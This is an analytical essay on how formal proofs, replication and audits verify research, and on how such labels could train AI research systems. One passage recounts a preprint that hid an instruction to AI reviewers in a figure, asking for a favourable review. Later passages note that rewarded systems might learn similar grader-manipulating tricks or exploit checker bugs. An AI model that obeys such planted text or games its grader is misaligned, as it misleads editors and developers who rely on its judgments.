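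The subject is catching up, and Wang lists recent Lean proofs on plasmas, on materials with random structure and on elliptic equations, which describe steady states such as a temperature that has stopped changing. The mathematicians who produced the elliptic proof believe it was the first machine-checked proof of a major theorem in the modern theory of such equations. Uda independently formalized an existence theorem for three-dimensional fluids at about the same time as Wang's work.

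AI has made missing theory much less of an obstacle. None of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested in 2025 could prove any of their 100 hardest problems in Lean. In August 2026, Claude wrote all the missing theory for Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days.

Gaps in the library still matter for trust when the missing concepts appear in the theorem's statement. Fermat's theorem mentions only whole numbers, but a reader of Wang's theorem has to know that its spaces of flows are the usual ones. Wang argues in a remark that they are for rectangular regions. Definitions in Mathlib have had many users, while those in a single project may have had one. Lean Pool, a collection of 129 projects and about 900,000 lines that fall outside Mathlib's scope, replaces Mathlib's demanding human review with automatic checks and language-model review. This lets it grow faster, but its definitions deserve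 a closer look before anyone relies on them.

For the same reason, success rates from one part of mathematics don't carry over to another. The public benchmark on Lean's website favours problems that need at most a page or so of definitions beyond Mathlib's. A high score on it would be weak evidence of success in a subject where most of the work is writing definitions.

Prices are hard to compare too. OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find its ten results of August 2026 would cost about $2,000. The estimate leaves out the cost of formalizing the results, which range from geometry to lattice cryptography.

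OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October and warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that all three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew came from a group without Lean proofs. This is only weak evidence that the manuscripts with Lean proofs are more reliable. If 58% of the manuscripts lacked a Lean proof, the same share as for the main results, three picked at random would all lack one about a fifth of the time. The three withdrawn manuscripts also shared a single error, so they aren't independent cases.

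### Software: the proved and unproved parts of a compiler

A program is already written in a formal language, so the hard part of verifying it is usually saying precisely what it should do. This is fairly clear for a compiler, which must translate a programmer's code into machine instructions that do the same thing.

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved correct in Rocq. The proof covers most but not all of the translation. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the resulting versions and compared the outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler has made a mistake.

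They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning, including CompCert. One of its mistakes involved this function:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should return 1, meaning "true". CompCert compared the numbers as if neither could be negative, which converted −1 to 4,294,967,295, so the function returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the compiler's front end, which prepares the code for the proved part. Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover such conversions.

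Csmith also exposed a problem that extending the proof alone would not have fixed. For some programs, CompCert produced an instruction with a number like −44,432 in a field whose minimum is −32,768. CompCert's formal description of the processor omitted that limit, so the proof was valid for the processor as described but not for the real one. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so no faulty software resulted.

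The researchers then tested a newer version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code. In all the other compilers, they had found bugs in the middle stages, which CompCert's proof covers. Random tests can't rule out every error, but this is good evidence that the proof prevents bugs in the stages it covers.

Research code rarely has a specification as clear as a compiler's. The specification may be just a few sentences in a methods section, and someone would have to turn them into a precise statement before anything could be proved about the code.

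### Cryptography: valid proofs and real attackers

A security proof typically shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also do something else that experts believe is infeasible. Its inputs are mathematical, so a proof assistant can check it.

Some of these proofs would have benefited from such a check. In *Proof errors*, Bernstein lists faulty proofs from many fields, including Phillip Rogaway's 2004 proof for OCB2, a scheme that encrypts a message and lets the recipient detect tampering. OCB2 became an international standard, but in 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and showed that practical attacks were possible. A proof for XCB, a scheme used in disk encryption, was published in 2007, and in autumn 2024 two teams independently announced that the proof was wrong.

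People found these errors without a proof assistant, but an attempt to formalize the proofs in full would have failed at the faulty steps. Unlike many errors in pure mathematics, the OCB2 error affected a scheme people were supposed to rely on, so there is a strong case for formalizing a security proof before a scheme becomes a standard.

Cryptographers have begun to check their proofs formally. FRI is a procedure for convincing someone that a long list of numbers comes close to fitting a simple formula (a polynomial of low degree) without making them read the whole list. Its soundness proof shows that a false claim is very unlikely to be accepted. zkSecurity's *Lean4 formalization of "A Simplified Round-by-round Soundness Proof of FRI"* describes how an employee formalized a recent version of that proof in about six weeks of part-time work, mostly with two AI tools. The formalization revealed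 no serious flaw, though a reader had already caught a mistake in an earlier draft of the paper presenting the proof.

The Lean version also proves that an honest participant always succeeds. This wasn't the paper's main concern, but it is a useful test of the definitions. A procedure accidentally defined to reject every claim would be useless, yet it would still be sound, since no false claim could succeed.

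One result that the paper cites is still unproved in Lean. The formalization also doesn't yet cover any program that carries out the procedure, so a programming mistake could make a product insecure even if every theorem is correct. An attacker might also learn a secret key from how long a computer takes to respond, which a proof about the messages alone doesn't address. Proof assistants help with faulty proofs, but not with valid theorems that people treat as proving more than they do. Bernstein mentions a survey by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that covers both problems in cryptography.

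### Theoretical physics: a condition that was too weak

Theoretical physicists often derive the consequences of a model. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) reports an error in one such derivation.

The Higgs field gives elementary particles their mass. The standard theory of particle physics has one such field, and the two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second. The model's potential assigns an energy to every combination of values the two fields can take. The model makes sense only if the potential is stable, meaning that this energy has a lower limit. Otherwise the fields could keep falling to lower energies.

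In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a condition for stability that became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith wanted to add the condition to Physlib, a Lean library for physics, and expected the work to be routine.

After a change of variables, the potential is

V = K J₂(k) + K² J₄(k).

K measures the overall size of the fields and is never negative. The direction k = (k₁, k₂, k₃) is a point in a ball of radius 1, and J₂ and J₄ are functions that depend on the model's parameters. The 2006 argument treats V as stable exactly when, for every k, either J₄ is positive or J₄ is zero and J₂ isn't negative. This is correct for any single direction. If J₄ is positive, the K² term dominates at large K, so V can't decrease without limit.

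But stability requires one lower limit for all directions together. Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only when k₁ is 1, and k₂ must then be 0 because k lies in the ball, so the condition holds. Where J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest value of V is −J₂²/(4J₄). Some directions on the edge of the ball give:

| k₁ | k₂ | Lowest value of V |
|---|---|---|
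| 0.6 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.25 |
| 0.98 | about −0.199 | −24.75 |
| 0.998 | about −0.063 | −249.75 |

V has a lowest value in each direction, but these values fall without limit as k₁ approaches 1, so the potential is unstable. A correct condition requires that J₄ is never negative and that a single number c satisfies J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ wherever J₂ is negative. V then never falls below −c. Lean accepted both the counterexample and the corrected condition.

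The paper's main theorem on stability is a reworking of the faulty condition. Tooby-Smith did not formalize the step from the condition to the theorem, so the Lean proof refutes only the condition. An argument on paper shows that the theorem is also false. The practical effect is probably small. The error concerns only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists use a simpler test, based on the K² term alone, that the error doesn't affect.

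Tooby-Smith chose this paper because it seemed easy to formalize and likely to be correct. It was one of the first physics research papers anyone had tried to formalize. He suggests that many other physics papers may contain such errors. One case can't show how common they are, but an error in a paper that seemed likely to be correct is more worrying than one in a paper that somebody already doubted.

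### An error in a quantum game

Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has found in a research-level physics paper. An Isabelle project arguably found one years earlier, in a paper published in the leading journal Physical Review Letters.

That paper is *Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies* (Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein, 1999). It adapts the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both cooperated than if they both defected.

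In the quantum version, the players act on a pair of entangled particles, which allows moves that the ordinary game lacks. In the last part of the paper, only Alice can use these moves. Bob can choose only an angle θ between 0° (cooperate) and 180° (defect). According to the paper, Alice has a "miracle move" that always gives her at least 3 points and leaves Bob with at most ½.

Bordg, Lachnitt and He (2020), in *Certified Quantum Computation in Isabelle/HOL*, formalized the game and found that this is false. At full entanglement, the scores are

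Alice: 3 − 2 sin θ

Bob: (1 + sin θ)/2.

If Bob cooperates or defects, sin θ is 0 and Alice gets 3 points and Bob gets ½, as the paper claimed, so testing only those two moves would have missed the problem. At every angle between 0° and 180°, Alice gets less than 3 and Bob gets more than ½. At 90°, for example, sin θ is 1 and both players get 1 point.

In *Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"* (2019), Bordg and He had already described the flaw, which had gone unnoticed for two decades. A survey had repeated it, with a plus sign in Alice's formula where there should be a minus. In a mailing-list reply to Chow about errors found by formalization, Paulson pointed out that the original paper had nearly a thousand citations. Its authors acknowledged the mistake, found a way to restore their conclusion and published a correction in 2020.

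The same paper shows that a proof assistant can confirm a theorem without checking whether its assumptions are realistic. Isabelle accepted a proof of the paper's main result, that the quantum game has an equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by switching alone, and that both players then get 3 points. But the result covers only a limited family of quantum moves. Benjamin and Hayden showed in *Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"* (2001) that the equilibrium disappears if the players can use every possible move. Bordg, Lachnitt and He agree that the limit is unlikely to reflect any reasonable physical constraint. Real players with quantum equipment would therefore have little reason to accept it.

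Lean can establish that a two-Higgs-doublet potential is stable, but only experiments can show whether a second Higgs doublet exists. Physicists already use Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, because its predictions match measurements. Many of them see little relevance in whether the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense, according to Hindustan Times. In October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved that it does, in a 1,147-page proof that the company had not released. Even if that proof were machine-checked, it would not add evidence that the theory describes the world.

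### Data-based science: what the arithmetic leaves out

In fields that work with data, re-running the analysis checks the arithmetic but can leave open whether the conclusion follows from it. For example, a researcher might compare 100 pupils who had private tutoring with 100 who didn't, find average test scores of 66 and 54, and conclude that tutoring raises scores by 12 points.

Suppose her dataset and code are public, and running the code gives averages of 66 and 54. This verifies the difference between them, but not that the pupils exist. Statistical checks can sometimes detect invented numbers, but records from outside the study are better evidence. A school could confirm that it had 200 such pupils and that they took the test that day.

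The test also has to measure what the researcher says it measures. If the tutors had practised the exact questions with their pupils, the scores would be genuine but a poor measure of how much mathematics the pupils knew. The file would not show this unless somebody had recorded what happened in the lessons.

Even with genuine data and a good test, the causal claim may be wrong. Say that pupils from richer families average 70 and those from poorer families average 50, with or without tutoring:

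| | Richer families | Poorer families | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutored | 80 pupils, average 70 | 20 pupils, average 50 | 66 |
| Not tutored | 20 pupils, average 70 | 80 pupils, average 50 | 54 |

In this example, tutoring has no effect, and the 12 points come entirely from differences between students whose families could afford it and those whose families couldn't. A reanalysis can reveal this by comparing students with similar family incomes, but only if the dataset includes income.

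A proof assistant can check part of the causal argument. Lean can confirm that a formula gives the effect of tutoring if certain assumptions hold, for example that the two groups would have had the same average without tutoring. Whether that assumption holds for these 200 pupils depends on how they came to be tutored. A randomised experiment would make it much more credible, because chance would decide who gets a tutor.

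### Machine learning: research that runs but doesn't answer the question

Machine learning papers seem well suited to verification because their experiments run on computers. A reader with the code, the data and enough computing power can often repeat the whole study. But some inputs can disappear permanently, such as when a company retires a model that researchers tested over the internet. Having all the inputs also doesn't guarantee that the experiments support the conclusion.

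In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do such research from start to finish. They took the central questions from two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public. One was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables have shifted from the data it was built to handle. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credit and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

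The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied a script to reproduce every result. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they didn't help with the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. One agent got a result that seemed to overturn its main finding, checked the statistics and found a mistake in them.

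The original authors still rejected both papers. The one on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the one on tables scored 1.

In the paper on tables, the agent tried six statistics based on the model's internal workings, and none detected shifts better than existing methods. The agent concluded that no useful signal of this kind exists, which Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called "a huge leap". If the script runs as described, re-running it can verify the six failures, but it can't show that every other statistic of this kind would fail too.

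In the other paper, the objections were about how the agent had set up the study. The traits it tested seemed hand-picked, and one of its measures may have been circular. A perfect re-run would not fix these problems either.

AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. The agents could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts, and over some fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its final reviews raised most of the experts' main objections, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. AI review might therefore help to catch faults that a re-run would miss. But Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive.

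The experiment covered only two papers, too few to show how often agents fail at research. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Despite these limits, one clear case is enough to show that a study can be fully reproducible and still not support its conclusion.

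### Laboratory work: what only replication can settle

In laboratory research, a program can check only what somebody recorded. It can recount the cells in a stored image or recompute a chemical yield, but it can't detect a contaminated sample, a mislabeled bottle or a faulty instrument.

Physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy ran into this problem in 2011. They timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, travelling about 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team had searched for a mistake for months, and re-running its analysis would have given the same result. In 2012 the team traced the early arrival mainly to a badly connected optical cable in the timing system. ICARUS, another experiment at the same Italian laboratory, measured neutrinos from CERN with its own detector and found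 that they travelled no faster than light.

Inspecting the equipment explained the error, but answering the scientific question took a new measurement. Most laboratory claims also need new measurements because they are general, such as the claim that a compound kills a type of tumour cell. The records of one experiment can show at most that some cells died on one occasion. Only a replication can show whether the same thing happens with fresh cells, a new batch of the compound and different people at the bench.

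How much a successful replication proves depends on what the two experiments share. If the second laboratory gets its cells from the first and the cells are mislabelled, both will report the same wrong result. A team that buys its own cells and measures their survival with a different instrument avoids that problem, but if it gets a different result, it will be harder to find out why.

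## Can verified results replace unflagged ones in training AI research systems?

Developers who train an AI system to do or judge research need a way to label which results are good. The easiest option is to treat every unflagged paper as correct. Verified results are more reliable, but they come mostly from work that a computer can check, so a system trained only on them may learn little about the rest of research.

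### One thousand results

Suppose a field has published 1,000 results, of which 200 are wrong, and readers have flagged 20 of the wrong ones. A developer who labels the other 980 as correct mislabels 180 of them, or 18.4%.

Now suppose that checks such as formal proofs pass 302 of the 980, and that two of the 302 are wrong anyway, perhaps because a formal statement didn't match its theorem. The 1,000 results then look like this:

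| Group | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Verified | 300 | 2 | 0.7% |
| Neither | 500 | 178 | 26.3% |

The verified group has a far smaller share of wrong results than the original 980. The group with neither label has a larger share than before, even though its papers haven't changed, because the checks removed 300 correct results and only two wrong ones.

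A developer who used that last group as examples of bad research would mislabel 500 of the 678 results, or almost three quarters. Most of the group are correct results that nobody has tried to check or that no available check covers.

Verification therefore creates a second positive-unlabeled problem. When a developer learns from flags, the known class is "wrong" and all other results are unlabeled. With checks, the known class is instead "verified correct", and an unchecked result may be right or wrong.

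### From "verified" to "correct"

It's easy to train an ordinary classifier to predict which results have passed a check, but a developer wants to know which ones are correct. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008), Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed how to get from one to the other:

P(verified | x) = c · P(correct | x)

Here x is the information the classifier is given about a result, such as its text and subject, and c is the probability that a correct result passes a check. If no wrong result passes, the probability that a result is verified is the probability that it's correct times the probability that a correct result like it passes. The formula assumes that this second probability is c for every correct result.

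In the example, 300 of the 800 correct results are verified, so c is 0.375. If the classifier gives a result a 30% chance of being verified, its chance of being correct is 0.3/0.375, or 80%. The two wrong results that passed make a negligible difference. A developer who doesn't know c can still rank results by how likely they are to be correct, since dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order.

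To estimate c, Elkan and Noto hold back some of the verified results and average the classifier's scores on them. This works if x is enough to determine whether a result is correct, because P(correct | x) is then 1 for each verified result and its score equals c. The text of a paper is rarely enough. Suppose x contains nothing useful to the classifier, so it gives all 1,000 results a score of 0.3. The average on the held-back results is then also 0.3, which the developer takes as c. Dividing each score by c gives every result a probability of 0.3/0.3 = 1 of being correct, including the 200 wrong ones.

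The assumption of a constant c causes more trouble, because formal libraries cover some subjects much better than others. Say that half of the 1,000 results are in algebra and half are about the equations of fluid flow, with the same number of errors in each half. Lean's library covers algebra better, so most of the verified results are there:

| | Algebra | Fluid equations |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 500 | 500 |
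| Correct results | 400 | 400 |
| Correct and verified | 270 | 30 |
| P(verified) | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| P(correct), using c = 0.375 for both | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| P(correct), using each subject's own c | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the developer would notice that the algebra figure of 1.44 is wrong. The 0.16 is more dangerous because it looks plausible, and a system trained on it would rate sound work on fluids as unreliable.

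Bekker and Davis describe methods that let c vary with x, but somebody still has to find the value of c for each subject. If few results in a subject are verified, the library may cover little of that subject, or many of the results may be wrong. The record of passes alone isn't enough to tell which.

Gaps in a proof library can make a single theorem harder to verify, as well as a whole subject. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* mentions an 18-page paper that could cite a deep result, while the Lean version had to derive it from first principles because the library didn't contain it. A correct theorem that depends on such a result is less likely to be verified than another in the same field that doesn't. Epoch AI calls this a limitation of any Lean-based benchmark built on open problems.

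### Disproofs, counterexamples and random audits

A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by collecting results that are known to be wrong. A formal disproof, meaning a proof that a claim is false, is as reliable as a formal proof. A counterexample that Lean accepts is equally reliable, such as Tooby-Smith's for the stability condition in the two-Higgs-doublet model. The developer should label the exact claim that failed, because a paper's main theorem can still be true when one of its lemmas is false.

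Retractions are less useful because journals retract papers for many reasons. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how Nick Brown, who helped devise the GRIM test, found an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure in a preprint. Tiny text in the same colour as the graph told the AI to write a balanced but favourable review. The publisher later retracted the published paper. Retraction Watch also reports that a psychology journal retracted a paper because its author refused to share the data. Both retractions seem justified, but neither shows that the paper's finding is false.

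Known errors are also not typical, since people mostly find the ones that are easy to find. To avoid this problem, auditors could draw 100 of the 678 unlabeled results at random and work on each until they know whether it's correct. They would find about 26 wrong ones. Allowing for chance, a developer could then estimate that about 18% to 35% of the 678 are wrong.

The auditors also have to settle the hard cases. If they settle only 70 of the 100 results and find 15 errors, the sample could contain anywhere from 15 to 45 errors.

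Auditing each subject separately would also show how c varies. In the example, 470 results about fluids are unverified, and 370 of those are correct. An audit of 50 of them might find 39 correct, which suggests that about 367 of the 470 are correct. Adding the 30 verified results gives 397, close to the true figure of 400.

Training on known correct, known wrong and unlabeled cases is called positive-negative-unlabeled learning. Its main technique is to estimate how well a classifier detects errors even when few errors are known. Suppose a classifier rejects 300 of the 1,000 results, including 15% of the verified ones. If the verified results are typical of correct results, the classifier also rejects about 15% of all 800 correct results, which is 120. The other 180 rejected results must be wrong, so it catches 180 of the 200 errors. This calculation requires knowing that about 800 results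 are correct, which the developer learns from the audit.

The estimate is too optimistic if verified results are easier to recognise as sound than other correct results. If the classifier rejects 15% of the 300 verified results but 30% of the other 500 correct ones, it rejects 195 correct results in total, so only 105 of its 300 rejections are incorrect results.

In *Semi-Supervised Classification Based on Classification from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2017), Sakai and colleagues combine this estimate with the ordinary one from labeled cases:

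R = (1 − η) · R(correct, wrong) + η · R(correct, unlabeled)

Each R estimates how often the classifier errs, using the kinds of cases in brackets, and training tries to minimize the total. The developer ignores the unlabeled results when η = 0 and the known errors when η = 1. A mirror-image version uses known errors and unlabeled results. Developers normally choose η by testing on labeled cases held back from training. For research, the audited results would be the best to hold back because the auditors drew them at random.

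### How a proof checker supplies rewards

A developer can also train an AI system without published results, using reinforcement learning. The system makes many attempts at a task, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. A proof assistant can calculate the reward automatically, for as many attempts as the developer can run.

Earlier provers had also learned from proof checkers, but AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, set the pattern for doing this on a large scale. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model first turned about a million written problems into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, one tactic at a time. Lean applied each tactic and returned either an error or what remained to be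 proved, and a search program explored the most promising continuations.

AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, so it learns to prefer short proofs. For example, the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even has three tactics and scores −3, while a proof with ten would score −10. AlphaProof then trains on the proofs it has found, which lets it prove harder statements.

Many of the 80 million statements were probably poor translations. This matters less for training than for verifying a paper, because AlphaProof can learn from a valid proof or disproof even if the statement was mistranslated.

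At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after people had translated them into Lean. It spent up to three days on a problem, generating variations of it and training on those.

Systems since AlphaProof mostly write Lean the way a programmer would. In a July 2025 discussion on the Lean community (2025) forum, Justin Asher compared AlphaProof's search to that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program. He contrasted this approach with newer work in which language models learn to write Lean code and check their steps as they go.

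*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if Lean accepts the complete proof and 0 if it doesn't. The model makes 32 attempts at each theorem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. If all 32 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need problems that are hard for the model but that it can sometimes solve.

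ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) learned by working with Lean and other tools over long attempts. It proved 33 of the 100 hardest algebra problems in Jiang and colleagues' collection. Every model they tested had scored zero on those problems. This is strong evidence that rewards from a proof checker can teach a system to prove difficult theorems, at least in a subject that Lean's library covers well.

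More has been published about what the strongest systems of 2026 have proved than about how they were trained. In September, Axiom Prover led Lean's public leaderboard with 264 problems solved. According to Lean's description, problems with a published written solution are preferred for the benchmark, so a high score partly reflects skill at formalizing known arguments. OpenAI has published Lean proofs, computing estimates and some reasoning summaries from its unreleased model. These help readers judge the results, but readers can't tell from them how much of the model's ability came from training with a Lean reward.

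### Valid but unimportant, unoriginal or unreadable

A reward based on Lean's proof checker measures whether a proof is valid and, if the developer penalizes each tactic, how long it is. A proof that 17 plus 18 equals 35 receives the full reward, so whoever chooses the problems has to select important ones.

A difficult theorem can also be less important than its announcement suggests. In October, OpenAI said that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, and a committee of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, objects that the proof establishes only "weak existence". The official description of the million-dollar problem accepts this only if the solver also proves further properties. The post is hostile in tone, but it quotes the official wording, so readers can check the objection. A follow-up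 on the same blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, notes that the committee's assessments mainly confirm that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. This is useful, but it doesn't settle how much the theorem matters.

Lean doesn't compare a proof with the literature either. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 all had Lean certificates, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Epoch AI warns that published solutions to its benchmark problems will eventually end up in training data. A model could then earn a reward for reproducing a memorized proof.

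Clarity is probably the most obvious omission. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Hindustan Times describes recent papers from AI companies as almost impenetrable to humans. Penalising each tactic in a Lean proof doesn't help, since a short proof can be harder to follow than a long one. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had people edit the text for readability for one of its most prominent October results, on the Riemann zeta function.

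Developers can also reward these qualities by having another AI model grade the work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to find faults in written proofs and uses its grades to train another. The resulting system reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This method works on ordinary prose, which Lean can't check, but the grader can be wrong or open to manipulation. A system rewarded for high grades might well learn tricks like the hidden instruction that Brown found.

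An AI grader's suspicion isn't a reliable label either. The *Information Age* article says that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, called it "a serious hallucination", but the article doesn't report any specific error that the model had found.

One sensible way to combine Lean's verdict (0 or 1) with the grader's score (between 0 and 1) is to multiply them. An invalid proof then scores 0 however well it is written, and a valid proof scores higher if it's clear. This only works for results that Lean can check.

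### What OpenAI's 722 manuscripts offer as training data

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows how imprecise real verification labels can be. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families, and about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. A family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 families in theoretical computer science, containing 73 papers, and puts a "Lean" badge on each family that has a formalization. The badge doesn't mean that Lean has checked every paper in the family. Developers should therefore label individual theorems rather than whole manuscripts.

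The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the next day had no Lean proofs, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. This is consistent with the sign error they shared, because a Lean proof that followed the same argument would have failed at that step. A classifier that treats the three papers as independent examples will give the error too much weight.

The 14 manuscripts that OpenAI revised are even harder to label, because a paper with an outdated citation shouldn't get the same label as one with a false theorem. According to Retraction Watch, the changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and fixing one obsolete citation. Infobae, citing The Conversation, says that some of the corrected papers had flaws that invalidated their conclusions.

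The corrections could still be excellent training material, because OpenAI has promised to keep the earlier versions public. Two versions of one paper share a topic, a style and an author, and differ mainly in the fault and its repair. The main danger of training on retractions is that a classifier learns to recognise the kind of paper whose faults tend to get caught, which wouldn't help it pick the sound version from two versions of the same paper.

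### Why three withdrawals are not an error rate

Three manuscripts are 0.4% of the 722, and all 17 that OpenAI withdrew or revised in the first day are 2.4%. Neither figure is an error rate, because nobody has published how many of the manuscripts anyone had read closely by then. It is also unclear who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae cites a Scientific American report that credits outside experts.

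Mowshowitz argues that the model's own checking must be pretty good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found a lot more by now. They do have the motive, but many of the papers are very hard to read, and mathematicians interviewed about the release expect that understanding it all could take months or years. We would therefore expect a short list of errors this soon after publication whether or not nearly all the papers are correct. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects there are more errors.

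The same problem affects any comparison between manuscripts with and without Lean proofs. Suppose there are 100 papers with Lean proofs and 100 without, and ten papers in each group contain flawed written arguments. Readers who trust Lean might examine 60 of the papers without Lean proofs but only ten of those with them. They would find about six flawed papers without Lean proofs and one with, although both groups contain ten. There are good reasons to trust a theorem that Lean has accepted, but withdrawal counts don't measure how much more reliable those manuscripts are.

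Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his subject, number theory. Infobae (2026) reports that he considered only seven relevant and that only one had a Lean proof, but doesn't make clear whether that was one of the seven or one of all 30. If it was one of the seven, the low share could easily be chance even if the true share were 42%. A share of one in 30 would suggest that formalization is much less common in number theory than in the rest of the collection, in which case a single value of c for the whole release would be badly wrong.

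A random audit would be especially informative because one model produced all the manuscripts, mostly with the same procedure, so differences between authors wouldn't skew the comparison. Mathematicians could randomly select, say, 30 manuscripts with a Lean proof and 30 without, give each the same amount of attention, and record faults in the theorem separately from faults in the written argument. Sixty papers would be too few for a precise error rate, but the result would be far more useful than a count of the faults people happen to report.

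The roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model are another source of data, though those it didn't solve are unlabeled. In September, an independent advisory group of mathematicians recommended that AI companies be more open about which problems their models had attempted, according to Infobae. With a list of attempted problems, a developer could at least see which subjects the published results overrepresent.

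### Training on verified results alone

The best argument for using only verified results is that training amplifies small weaknesses in a grader. Suppose a system writes 1,000 proofs of hard theorems and ten are valid. An AI reviewer accepts all ten, but also about 50 (5%) of the 990 invalid ones. About 83% of the rewarded proofs are then invalid, and the system learns to write more like them. A proof checker that wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 100,000 would almost certainly reward only the ten valid ones. Checkers have bugs too, and a system under training may find them, but developers can fix a bug much more easily than a reviewer's poor judgement.

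Rewarding a system for avoiding flags would be even worse. In the example of 1,000 results, 180 of the 200 wrong ones have no flag, so they would get the same reward as correct ones, and the system would learn to make the kinds of mistakes that nobody notices.

However, verified results are not a fair sample of research. In the example with two subjects, 90% of the verified results are in algebra, which makes up only half of the field. A developer can compensate by weighting each of the 30 verified results on fluids nine times as heavily as a result in algebra. But the 300 weighted results then provide only about as much information as 108 equally weighted ones (the square of the total weight, 540², divided by the sum of the squared weights, 2,700). If those 30 were unusually easy to formalize, the weighting would also give an unrepresentative group nine times the influence. Weighting cannot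 help where there are no verified results, as is the case for most claims in laboratory science.

This bias becomes more serious when a system chooses its own problems, because a system rewarded only for checkable results has an incentive to avoid questions whose answers can't be checked, however important they are. According to Infobae, some of the questions answered in the October manuscripts are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed the questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond to Scientific American's question about this.

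Verified results would still be enough if skills learned from them carried over to other research. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics carried little of that gain over to other tasks. But in a controlled experiment that trained copies of one model only on mathematics, skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over much better than those learned by imitating worked solutions.

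*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that whether training on one subject helps with another depends on the subject. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science questions even when they trained on other subjects, but they needed training on the same kind of task to improve at logic puzzles, simulations and tables. Both studies used fairly small models and mostly questions with definite answers, so they give little evidence about whether a model trained on proofs would design a better experiment or notice that its evidence doesn't support its conclusion.

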